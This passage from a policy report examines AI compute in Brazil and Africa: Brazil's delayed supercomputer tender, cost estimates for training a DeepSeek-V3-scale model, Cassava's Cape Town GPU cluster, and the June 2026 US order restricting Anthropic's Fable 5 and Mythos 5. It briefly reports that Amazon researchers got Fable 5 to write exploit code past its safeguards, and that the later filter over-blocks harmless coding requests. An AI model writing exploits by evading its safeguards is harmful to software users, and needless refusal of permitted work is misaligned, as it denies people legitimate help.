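FACC moved the opening of bids to 4 November, ten days after the second round of the presidential election. Queiroz found no evidence of an electoral motive but pointed out that companies might raise their prices to cover the political risk. Lula's opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, had not made clear in his programme what he would do with the purchase. A new government could have stopped it fairly easily, since FACC's specifications suspend payment if the funder drops the project for any reason.

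Lula won on 25 October with 51.78% of the valid votes and will begin his new term on 5 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled. If the result stands, the president who announced the machine will still be in office when FACC chooses a supplier, which removes the biggest political risk. Politics is also a poor explanation for the suspension, because it came four days after Lula won.

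The new Congress will be harder for Lula to work with. Bolsonaro's party will have 28 of the 81 senators and 121 of the 513 deputies, according to Exame's *Lula é reeleito presidente para 4º mandato em virada histórica* (2026). Congress votes on the federal budget every year, and FACC can pay only as money arrives from Finep, so politics could still affect the purchase after a contract is signed.

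### The Rio machine and the chip programme

The Rio project has a larger budget, R$1.276 billion over five years, and the government wants to start operations in July 2027. RNP, the network that connects Brazil's universities and research institutes, would run it with Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, and iFlytek, best known for speech recognition. Vilela reports that the partners also plan to develop a national language model and smaller models in Portuguese, train staff and build Brazilian software for the machine.

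The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that the Rio machine will be less powerful than the one in Macaíba, although it costs more. The Rio budget also pays for work on models, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. RNP has a direct agreement with its partners for the Rio machine, while the Macaíba machine goes to tender. The Rio machine could therefore open first, but the government would have less evidence that it had paid a fair price.

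The chip programme is much slower, and the government expects it to take 10 to 15 years. The Eldorado Institute in Campinas will lead the Brazilian work together with researchers and companies in Barcelona. The chips will use RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). Anyone can design a RISC-V chip without paying for a licence, whereas Intel and Arm control the instruction sets used in most of today's computers and phones. Even with a free instruction set, Brazil would have to design a fast AI chip, write the software for it and find a factory to make it, and the most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan.

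The same package includes a national cloud service and a structure for algorithmic transparency, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026).

### Why buy from both sides

The government says it is dividing the money so as "not to depend on a single company, technology or country" (The Next Web, 2026). The United States controls who may buy Nvidia's best chips, and its rules change quickly. In January 2025 it announced a rule that would have capped most countries, including Brazil, at roughly 50,000 advanced chips, then withdrew it four months later. Huawei and iFlytek have been on an American trade blacklist since 2019, so a country that relied only on them would also be exposed to American restrictions. Exame reports that recent nationality-based limits on access to AI models had alarmed governments that depend on one foreign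 supplier. In July Brazil also joined the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.

Nvidia and Huawei chips need different low-level software, so engineers will have to adapt and test their programs twice, and neither machine can easily take over work from the other. This is a burden for a country short of specialists. Using both suppliers is still reasonable protection against a sales ban, because if one country banned sales, Brazil could keep running and expanding the machine built with the other country's chips. It does much less for everyday independence, since Brazil will depend on two foreign suppliers instead of one.

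FACC has tried to limit that dependence through the contract. The supplier must license the essential software permanently. It can't send data about users or their work out of the machine without permission, or install updates remotely unless the buyer agrees. Models trained on the machine must also run on other companies' hardware, and bidders that can't show this are disqualified. If these clauses survive the revision, Brazil would have good control over what happens on the machine.

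The contract can't give Brazil control over replacements or the next generation of chips. The new 20% score for local production doesn't help much, because a company can earn it by manufacturing servers in Brazil around foreign-designed chips. FACC also wants the supplier to provide at least 5% of the machine's capacity early, so that teams can start work before the machine opens. The erratum lets the supplier do this from a remote site, including a commercial cloud, and Queiroz found no clear requirement that the site be in Brazil. The programme could therefore start training its first model abroad, even though it is meant to reduce foreign dependence.

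### What a training run would cost

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, calculate whether Brazil and Mexico could afford to train a large model from scratch. Their benchmark is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb that Florez used for Latam-GPT gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this training. The researchers assume 3 × 10²⁴, about 24 times the amount in Florez's plan for Latam-GPT.

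Their formula for the number of chips is:

GPUs = total operations ÷ (training time in seconds × peak speed of one GPU × 0.552)

The last number is the utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. The researchers put an H100's peak at 2,000 trillion operations a second, so its useful speed at this utilisation is 1.104 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.58 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore need 349 chips for 90 days, or 210 for 150 days. At the same utilisation, a machine that really had 7,200 petaflops would finish in just under nine days.

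The study's text doesn't always match its formula. The researchers write that the 150-day run needs about 350 H100s, but that is the 90-day figure. They also write that longer schedules reduce total energy use, but by their own method a longer run only reduces the number of chips to buy. Running 349 chips for 90 days or 210 chips for 150 days takes about 755,000 GPU-hours, and so uses the same electricity.

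A bigger problem is that the totals in the cost table don't match the researchers' stated rates, which are 30% for the rest of the equipment and, for Brazil, a 16% import duty. The totals match an added 20% and no duty. For example, 349 chips at $33,000 each, plus 20%, cost $13.82 million, which is exactly the figure they give for Mexico. Brazil's figure should be 16% higher than Mexico's but is slightly lower. The last column of this table applies the stated rates.

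| Scenario for Brazil | Chips by the formula | Equipment cost in the study | Cost at the stated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 349 | $13.8 million | $17.4 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.3 million | $10.5 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32.2 million | $40.5 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,344 | $19.3 million | $24.3 million |

All the corrected costs are still below $52 million, the ceiling that the researchers took from the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme. Electricity adds less than $0.4 million in every case.

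Other assumptions matter more than these slips. The H100's assumed speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second is for FP8. In FP16, without the shortcut, an H100 is about half as fast, so a 90-day run would need about 707 chips and cost Brazil $35 million. The researchers rated the older A100 in FP16, so their comparison favours the H100. With both chips in FP16, the difference in cost is small, which weakens their conclusion that the choice of chip decides whether a project is affordable.

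A utilisation of 55% is also optimistic. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, nearly four times the study's figure. It used the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower connections between chips, so a team with H100s might do somewhat better. At DeepSeek's rate, a 90-day run would take about 1,300 chips and cost Brazil $64 million, above the ceiling. A 150-day run would take about 775 chips and cost $39 million. The study's advice to treat time as a policy lever is therefore better than its figures suggest, because a longer schedule could bring a realistic run back within the budget.

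The estimate also omits staff, data, buildings, the experiments before a big run, and failed runs. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier experiments too. Fifty engineers at $100,000 a year would add $5 million annually. The cost of failed runs is harder to estimate, and a first-time team should expect several. Serving the finished model to the public would be a further expense.

Renting would be cheaper than buying for a single run. At the world average price in May 2026, the study's 755,000 GPU-hours would cost $5.5 million to rent, and DeepSeek's 2.8 million GPU-hours would cost about $20 million. A buyer keeps the chips, though, so buying makes sense if other projects will keep them in use.

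Brazil can afford a training run of this size on any of these figures, since even the $64 million version costs only about a third of the money FACC has available.

### What has held Brazil back

Most of the delay since August 2026 comes from procurement. FACC had the money, a site and a president who wanted the machine, but it stopped because its own documents needed more work. Part of the difficulty comes from buying chips, storage, training, research partnerships and local production in a single tender, and from banning joint bids. This makes one company responsible for everything, but it may also keep out groups that would have been good at different parts of the job.

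A smaller first purchase might have avoided some of this. At the study's stated rates, the 349-chip cluster would cost about R$90 million, well below the roughly R$251 million above which Brazilian law treats contracts as large-scale and can require extra guarantees. A single R$959 million order does give the buyer the bargaining power to demand five years of support and staff training, but if the government had started with a few hundred chips in 2025, Brazilian teams could be training models on them now.

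Brazil does build smaller machines. On 27 October, two days before FACC suspended its tender, the Federal University of Minas Gerais opened a computer called Soberano ("sovereign") with eight H200 chips, as Estado de Minas' *UFMG lança supercomputador "Soberano" de IA para mapear território nacional* (2026) reports. Brazilian teams designed, installed and configured it. It is meant for mapping from satellite and drone images and is far too small to train a large language model, but its chips have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to run DeepSeek-V3. A Brazilian university or regulator could use a machine of this kind to test a large open-weight model in depth without waiting for Macaíba.

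The other problem is that the government changed the number of machines, the main site and the type of chip between October 2025 and August 2026. Some changes were improvements, since a large machine built on RISC-V chips would have been risky, but each one required new specifications and negotiations. More than two and a half years after Lula asked for a plan, there is still no contract for the main computer.

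Nobody knows yet whether Brazil has enough staff to run the machine, because it has not been built. FACC seems worried about this, since the specifications require the supplier to give 40 engineers a 320-hour course, keep at least one of its own engineers in Brazil, and train 1,000 specialists in three years. But the minimum training for each specialist is only 40 hours. The government has also spoken of training 5,000 people in five years. The laboratory responsible for the project is in Petrópolis, about 2,000 kilometres from Macaíba, so it will need a local team or a very good remote one.

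FACC also wants the supplier's senior researchers to provide 1,200 hours of mentoring a year. The 15 listed subjects include model evaluation and the security of AI systems, which would be useful to anyone in Brazil who wants to test models. If the laboratory divided the time equally among the subjects, those two would get a total of 160 hours a year, about four weeks of one person's work.

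## GPUs in Africa: Cassava's data centres and the Cape Town research cluster

Africa got a large AI machine running before Brazil did, mainly because a private company bought it and had no public tender to correct. Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre group founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs in Cape Town and sells computing time on them. The University of Cape Town (UCT) is also preparing a research cluster there with British and Canadian public money, and will share its computing time among researchers.

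### What Cassava promised and what it runs

In April 2025 Cassava's chief executive, Hardy Pemhiwa, said that South Africa would have 3,000 GPUs by June and the continent would have 12,000 within three to four years, according to TechCentral. The remaining GPUs would go to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. News Ghana's *Strive Masiyiwa Partners with NVIDIA to Bring AI Supercomputing to Africa* gave a tighter schedule, in which the other sites would follow the first within 18 months, or by about the end of 2026. Cassava expected to spend up to $720 million.

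Cassava had no working machine by the end of June 2025. In November Masiyiwa told a conference in Cape Town that the company had acquired 12,000 GPUs, that they had reached the city in about 28 containerised shipments and that installation had begun, according to Mzekandaba's *Cassava's Cape-based AI factory makes headway* (2025). The number is hard to believe, because 12,000 GPUs would have cost at least $540 million at TechCentral's price of $45,000 to $60,000 each, and Cassava had raised at least $310 million over the previous year, according to Semafor's *Nvidia invests in pan-African tech firm Cassava*. Six months later Ziaad Suleman, who heads the company in South Africa, called 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs an "aspiration" that depended on demand and investment, according to ITWeb's *Cassava plans AI factory in Joburg, as Cape Town goes live*. Masiyiwa was probably describing the number agreed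 with Nvidia, of which only the first part had arrived.

The best evidence of what Cassava runs comes from TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. In June 2026 the Cape Town machine ranked 36th, at 77.8 petaflops in FP64. Its entry doesn't list a GPU count, but the core count allows an estimate. Each server has two 48-core processors and eight H200 GPUs. TOP500 appears to count the 132 processing units in an H200 as cores, which would give each server 96 + 1,056 = 1,152 cores. The machine's 285,696 cores would then make exactly 248 servers, or 1,984 GPUs.

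That matches the "2 000-GPU" facility in Tredger's *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (2026). Spheron's *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026) lists 3,000 GPUs as operating, which appears to repeat the original plan as fact.

The Cape Town cluster's 2,000 H200s have a combined speed of about 2,000 petaflops in FP16, over a quarter of what Lula announced for Macaíba. The cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about two months if it were used for nothing else.

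The machine was "fully operational" by October 2026 under the name Mufungi, Shona for "one who thinks", according to Daily News' *Cassava supercomputer ranked 36th on TOP500 list* (2026). Cassava therefore delivered two-thirds of its first instalment about a year late. It still had a working machine within 19 months of the announcement, and Brazil has spent longer than that without signing a contract.

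None of the other four countries in the plan has a running site. Cassava has space for 20 megawatts in Johannesburg but no construction date, and Suleman said that money and competing priorities would affect the timing (Bannier, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). In Egypt, it has agreements with Vodafone and the engineering company Elsewedy Electric for a data centre with 20 megawatts in its first three years. Cassava now aims to have 40,000 GPUs by 2030, twenty times its current number. It is trying to raise up to $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors, but the talks have not produced a deal (Musonza, 2026, *Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies Seeks $1B for African AI Hubs*).

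### Who uses it and at what price

In November 2025, before Cassava's machine opened, the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that several organisations it funds would be the first charitable users. They included Digital Green, which runs a chatbot for farmers in Ethiopia and Kenya; Jacaranda Health, which advises mothers in Kenya; and Rising Academies, whose tools serve more than 250,000 students in four countries. The foundation did not state how many hours they would get or at what price. Zindi, the network behind the 5% figure, is also a partner. More recently, in November 2026, Mauritius Telecom signed a memorandum with Cassava on computing for its AI services, including a school platform, according to IT-Online's *Cassava, Mauritius Telecom sign MoU on AI services and education in Africa* (2026). A memorandum of this kind is a statement of interest and need not lead to any spending.

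Cassava has not published the names of its paying customers or how it divides the machine's capacity among them. Daily News mentions both African and international customers, which fits Pemhiwa's 2025 statement to TechCentral that Cassava could sell spare capacity to Nvidia's cloud clients anywhere in the world. Such sales help the company's finances, but they also mean that a laboratory in Nairobi may have to wait while a GPU in Cape Town is used by a firm in Europe.

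The only public evidence on utilisation (the share of time that the chips are busy) is a remark by Vinay Hiralall, an executive at a Cassava subsidiary, who told Bannier that the company's sites had reached capacity sooner than expected. Hiralall gave no figure, and Cassava has a commercial interest in reporting high demand. "Capacity" may also mean that customers have reserved all the chips, even if some sit idle. But if the chips really are in full use, Tsado and Miller's demand estimate was far too low. They put three years of unmet training demand at 7 million GPU-hours, which the Cape Town GPUs could supply in about five months.

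Cassava had announced no prices by December 2025, according to Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025), and its unverified entry in viabandwidth, a directory of GPU sellers, still lists none. In South Africa, an Nvidia GPU generally cost about $10 an hour in early 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories* (2026).

CloudAfrica, a local rival, does publish prices. Its page *H200 Powered AI Infrastructure* offers one H200 for R75,000, or about $4,400. The page lists this as an hourly price, but it is presumably monthly, since the company bills by the month and $4,400 an hour would be far above market rates. That works out to about $6 an hour if the card is in use all month. Spheron, which rents out GPUs located elsewhere, charged $4.87 an hour for an H200 and $2.65 for an H100 at the end of November 2026.

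The renters in Tsado and Lee's study had around $1,000 a month to spend. That would rent one of Spheron's H200s for nearly seven hours a day, but it wouldn't cover CloudAfrica's smallest package, a quarter of a GPU for about $1,460 a month. Installing GPUs in Africa has so far done little for these renters unless someone else pays.

One body that might pay is the AI Skills and Compute Africa Foundation, which opened its headquarters in Kigali in 2026 with seed money from Cassava. It aims to give computing grants to 25,000 innovators and support 10,000 researchers, according to Zawya. Those targets are very large for the hardware. Dividing the whole Cape Town machine equally among the 25,000 innovators would give each about two GPU-hours a day. With 5% of the machine, each would get 35 GPU-hours a year, enough for one or two small fine-tuning jobs. Cassava has promised the foundation dedicated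 computing time but has not said how much.

### The university's cluster

UCT's African Compute Initiative was set up for researchers. It is funded by AI for Development, a £58 million programme of Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The cluster gets only part of that sum, and UCT did not give the amount or the number of GPUs when it announced the project. The university called it the largest GPU cluster in Africa dedicated to AI research. Such claims are common in South Africa. IT-Online calls Cassava's machine Africa's most powerful supercomputer, and three companies that opened a cluster of 400 newer B300 chips in 2026 advertise "Africa's most powerful AI cloud", as Goldstuck reported in *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud*.

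UCT planned to open the cluster within 12 months of announcing it. It expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300 within three years, spread over at least five institutions. That is far fewer than Zindi's 11,000 members, but the target is more believable than the foundation's because UCT already runs ilifu, a research cloud for astronomy and biology with more than 600 active users. The new cluster will use the same open-source software, so UCT should be able to run it with people it already has or knows how to train, which makes staffing less of a concern than in any other project so far.

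There are no rules yet for allocating time on the cluster. Annette Hübschle, a social scientist at UCT, will lead a study of who gets access and who doesn't, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, and her team will use the results to develop a fair allocation method. Studying access before setting the rules is sensible, but the first hundred users, who will probably be close to UCT, may establish habits that are hard to change later. UCT also plans workshops for early-career researchers and under-represented groups.

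For doctoral students, this route is clearly better than Cassava's if their institution is one of the few taking part. A start-up with paying customers will probably have to rent GPUs.

### Schemes without money

African governments have announced much larger sums than either project needs. In April 2025, at a summit in Kigali, 52 countries signed a declaration that included a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, more than 80 times the cost of Cassava's 12,000 GPUs. By January 2026 the fund had no working structure, funding formula or public timetable, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Governments also had not settled who would sit on the council meant to oversee it. A Moroccan official found it encouraging that someone had at least worked out the cost. But public debt across the continent averaged 66% of annual output in 2024, and more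 than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, so most signatories seem unlikely to pay in.

In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a separate $10 billion fund for AI and other frontier technology (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026). The fund had no named backers.

Nigeria's proposal of October 2026 is cheaper and more interesting. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, wants to connect Nigerian GPUs to machines in Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya so that a team with a large job could use all of them, according to Addeh (2026), in *FG*. The Gates Foundation paid for the Rwandan GPUs, but the minister's representative announced no budget for the link or the Nigerian machine.

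The plan also has a technical problem. GPUs training a large model together must constantly exchange results, so builders put them in one room with very fast cables. A message takes 191 milliseconds to travel from Lagos to Nairobi and back, compared with 114 for Lagos to London, according to measurements that Spheron cites. The Nairobi trip takes longer because much traffic between African cities passes through Europe. Some newer training methods let distant clusters exchange results less often, but they lose some efficiency or quality. Pooling would work much better as a shared booking system, in which a Nigerian team sends a whole job to whichever country has free machines. That would reduce idle time, but it wouldn't achieve the minister's goal of training models too large for any single site.

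Cassava has money for the machine it runs and is looking for more. UCT has public money for a cluster of unknown size. The $60 billion fund, the $10 billion fund and the pooling plan have no announced money.

### Is it worth building locally?

A team in Lagos can rent an H100 abroad. Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* (2026) lists prices of $1.87 to $6.15 an hour across 12 cloud providers in March 2026. Even the top of that range is less than half of Signwl's price for Africa, though the two sources may track different sellers. This price gap is the first argument against building data centres locally. The others are that African sites face power cuts, may stand idle and hold chips that lose value quickly.

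Idle time and ageing matter most, and both can be roughly quantified. Cassava's plan comes to $60,000 per GPU. The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026) says this total covers supporting infrastructure as well as processors. The table divides the $60,000 by the hours the chip is in use.

| Share of time in use | Cost per used hour, five-year life | Cost per used hour, three-year life |
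|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.37 | $2.28 |
| 50% | $2.74 | $4.57 |
| 25% | $5.48 | $9.13 |

Owners also pay for staff, electricity and interest. Boyd Chislett, another Cassava executive, told the same conference in 2026 that 40,000 GPUs need more than 100 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts each. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would therefore add about 25 cents an hour per GPU. Borrowing at 10% would add as much as 70 cents an hour for a chip in constant use, and twice that for one used half the time. Compared with Spheron's price of $4.87 an hour for an H200, a local owner would therefore break even by using the chips roughly half the time if they last five years. If they last only three, the owner must use them most of the time to break even.

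Delay makes this worse. If Cassava's GPUs arrived by November 2025 and began work in June 2026, they lost about a tenth of a five-year life, worth around $12 million, before they brought in any revenue. The H200 was already a generation old by then. Nigeria's minister said that fast-moving chip technology could leave countries like Nigeria permanently behind.

Unreliable power is a weaker objection, at least in South Africa. Data centre operators there buy solar power from distant farms and keep large fleets of diesel generators, so customers rarely notice a blackout. These measures raise prices, and the generators pollute. The objection is much stronger in places with worse grids and no companies used to working around them.

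According to Spheron, which has an interest in the question, South African, Nigerian and Kenyan law restricts the export of personal data but allows it with proper safeguards, and only Kenya's rule for data strategic to the state clearly requires a domestic server. Supporters of building data centres locally are therefore mostly wrong when they argue, as they often do, that personal data must stay in the country. Banks and ministries may have stricter contracts.

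Local GPUs have some advantages over GPUs rented abroad. CloudAfrica bills in rand, which spares its customers the payment and currency problems of renting abroad. Answers also reach users in Johannesburg faster from a local machine than from London, which is 166 milliseconds away. Engineers learn to run a 248-server cluster by working on one. And a local machine keeps working if a foreign cloud company closes its accounts in a country. Local GPUs are therefore partly insurance, and it seems reasonable to pay a dollar or two more per hour for some local computing, but not for every training run.

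On these numbers, a country should first subsidise renting, measure how many hours its researchers use, and then buy enough machines to cover the steady part of that demand. Cassava bought machines first, and this may have worked because its customers include large firms and foreign clients.

### What a state controls when it hosts the chips

Cassava describes its sites as "sovereign" AI. Goldstuck reports that Cassava's rivals use the word to mean a country's ability to develop and run AI within its own jurisdiction, with infrastructure and data under local control. A machine in Cape Town meets the jurisdiction part of that definition. South African authorities can inspect and tax the building and, with a court order, shut it down. The country's data regulator has shown it is willing to act by fining the government's justice department R5 million for ignoring an enforcement notice.

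Enforcement against data centres has been gentler. Cassava's subsidiary Africa Data Centres installed four large diesel generators near Johannesburg in 2021 without the required environmental permission and applied for it later, according to Daily Maverick. The law allows a company to apply afterwards and pay a fine.

Only South Africa has this jurisdiction. A Kenyan clinic that uses the Cape Town machine sends its data abroad, as it would with a server in London, and Kenya's regulator has no power to enter the building. Keeping data in Africa may be a worthwhile political aim, but hosting it in Cape Town gives the continent's other 53 countries no control over it.

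South Africa doesn't control its supply of chips. Only Nvidia can provide more H200s or their successors, and the United States can restrict their export. If sales stopped, the machine would keep working until parts failed, but Cassava couldn't expand it. Supply also depends on Nvidia's own plans. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had made the agreement with Masiyiwa, resigned on 12 November 2026. The Herald Ghana found no African partner reporting a delay, and Nvidia said that customer commitments would continue, so his resignation is not yet a problem.

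Software ties the machine to Nvidia more closely than the chips do. Cassava's developer platform uses Nvidia's software components, and in October 2026 the company added Nvidia's Nemotron models and OpenShell security software, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* (2026). Rafay Systems, a supplier quoted in the company's earlier launch statement, is also American. The Nemotron models are open-weight, so Cassava could keep running them whatever Nvidia decided. The platform also sends requests to other companies' APIs, and the local GPUs make no difference to those requests.

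Cassava's **ownership** is mixed. It has its headquarters in Britain, Google and Nvidia hold shares, and the International Development Finance Corporation, an American government agency, has put money in. In January 2026 South Africa's Competition Commission recommended approval of a deal that would give Stanlib, a local asset manager, joint control of the South African data centre buildings and an option on full control. Stanlib would be the landlord and have no say over who uses the GPUs. CloudAfrica advertises that it is a South African company with "no US reach", meaning that the US Cloud Act doesn't apply to it. It is legally unclear whether the act covers Cassava, but a government should allow for that possibility because the company does business in the United States.

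Cassava sets the price of its GPU time, and ministries and universities compete for that time with customers from richer countries. A government could change this by buying hours in advance or by making cheap public access a condition of a permit or tax break. No African government has announced such a deal with Cassava.

Hosting a data centre therefore lets a state block work done there, but doesn't give the state a way to use the GPUs itself. The power to block work would be useful if someone were training a dangerous model in Cape Town, but a health regulator needs a few GPUs for a few weeks at a price it can afford.

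Neither Cassava nor UCT has announced any computing time for safety testing. UCT lists climate modelling, epidemic forecasting, African languages and astronomy as intended uses. Cassava's new security software limits what customers' AI agents can do while they run, which is useful protection, but it doesn't provide outside testing of the models. None of the Kigali foundation's four priorities is evaluation.

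One per cent of the Cape Town machine, about 20 GPUs, would be enough to change this. They could run two copies of DeepSeek-V3 for testing, with four chips left over for smaller models. At Spheron's rate for an H200, 20 GPUs would cost about $850,000 for a full year, and most tests would need only a few weeks. UCT is the easier place to start because Hübschle's team has not yet written the rules and could reserve a share for evaluation before the first users arrive.

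## When access to foreign models is limited

Local GPUs don't help a company whose product runs on a model in an American data centre. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public could not use either for almost three weeks, when one returned. Exame was referring mainly to this episode when it said that limits based on nationality had alarmed governments that relied on a single foreign supplier.

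### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused most requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer limits and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing security flaws in software.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter barring every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Its older models remained available.

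The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every weaker model the company tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that result. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

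OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model in the same period. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 government-approved companies could use it from 26 June. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request. It chose partners one by one and applied no nationality rule, so only the Anthropic order really fits Exame's description.

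| Model | Limited access in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | From 7 April | Anthropic | 12 American companies at first |
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the ban to Americans | Nobody |
| Mythos 5 | From 12 June | As for Fable 5 | Nobody until 26 June, then some American organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | Around 20 companies |

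The best-documented case in either region is Siglia, a South African start-up that used 275 software agents to build digital products for corporate clients. Its co-founder Dewald van Staden spent that Friday deploying new agents on Fable 5 and found on Sunday morning that all the agents had stopped working, according to TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*. The order had arrived at 11:21 pm South African time on Friday, so the agents had probably been down for more than a day before anyone noticed. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.8, was available throughout, and software that switched to it automatically would have kept most of the work going. Such switching is easy to set up, but it would not help if a future order covered every model a company sells.

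There is little evidence of other losses in the two regions. *O interruptor da Inteligência Artificial* (Teixeira, 2026) describes financial platforms and company workflows that stopped almost overnight, but its account is worldwide. Paying customers in Lagos and Lima lost Fable 5, as did those in Ohio, and the total losses in either region are unknown.

The shutdown also can't have started Brazil's search for its own computing power. Cardoso (2026) points out in *Soberania digital* that the national AI plan already included a reference to protecting the country against "cerceamento tecnológico", or technological curtailment. The June order gave the government a vivid example of that risk.

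### How a decision abroad reaches a user

Export rules have the longest reach. The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Mythos 5 through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*). The requirement covered exports, re-exports and transfers inside the United States (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, CNN). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that such a rule may also apply to API calls from internal tools and automated agents. A bank in Nairobi that has never heard of Anthropic could therefore lose its customer-service software because the Kenyan firm that wrote it used an American model.

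Users abroad get little warning when US policy on access to models changes, so a developer in Bogotá can't plan around it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). In July a White House official told reporters that decisions about releasing models "rest entirely with the companies", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A month earlier the Commerce Department had demanded a licence for a model already on sale.

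American AI companies also set their own limits and sell access only in countries on a published list. In September 2025, Anthropic added a ban on any company that Chinese entities control or majority-own, wherever it is based, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. The ban would cover a Chinese-owned telecoms contractor in Lusaka even if every engineer there were Zambian.

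Identity checks could make the next order much worse for foreigners. In June, Anthropic had no quick way to separate Americans from everyone else, so a ban on foreigners also cut off American customers, who could complain to their own government. If AI companies start checking passports, the US government could cut off Africa and Latin America without affecting American users, and it would face much less opposition at home.

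Price changes are more common and probably affect more people. When Fable 5 came back, most paying subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. For a team with a fixed budget in naira or pesos, such a change can have the same effect as a ban.

The supplier can also retire a model. Suppose a tax office builds a Hausa chatbot on one version, and its staff spend months checking the answers. When the supplier withdraws that version, the office has to move to a newer one and check everything again, because the old results may not hold. A model can change under the same name, too. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have to test it again in July and watch for notices that Opus 4.8 had answered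 instead.

### Which models developers build on

After the shutdown, van Staden quoted estimates from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. It estimates that the leading American laboratories receive 90% of the world's AI web traffic and 35% of its API traffic. TechCentral's writer concluded that the Global South relies wholly on foreign goodwill. That is roughly right for people who use chatbots, if the pattern holds in Africa. For developers, the estimates suggest the opposite, because about two-thirds of API traffic goes to other providers. Neither estimate is specific to Africa or Latin America. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they are probably more willing than most developers to use cheap Chinese models.

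Individual projects use a mix of closed and open-weight models. Siglia's agents ran on a closed American model, Latam-GPT started from Meta's open-weight Llama, and Cassava offers Nvidia's open-weight models alongside other companies' APIs. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative for many projects. Gorsky (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a conference in Addis Ababa, that these models have largely caught up in the broad middle of the market, while American companies keep the lead on the hardest tasks. A speech tool for farmers or a chatbot for municipal services needs only a mid-range model, so losing the best American model would hurt such projects less than the June headlines suggested.

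### Do restrictions push users elsewhere?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. Gomes starts from the shortage of GPUs, which leaves most countries dependent on a few foreign cloud companies or on open weights small enough to run on their own machines. If governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, people will still want AI. Some will secretly use forbidden tools at work, which security staff call shadow AI. Others will move to suppliers outside Western regulation, or run a downloaded model where nobody can see what it does. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI than they did before.

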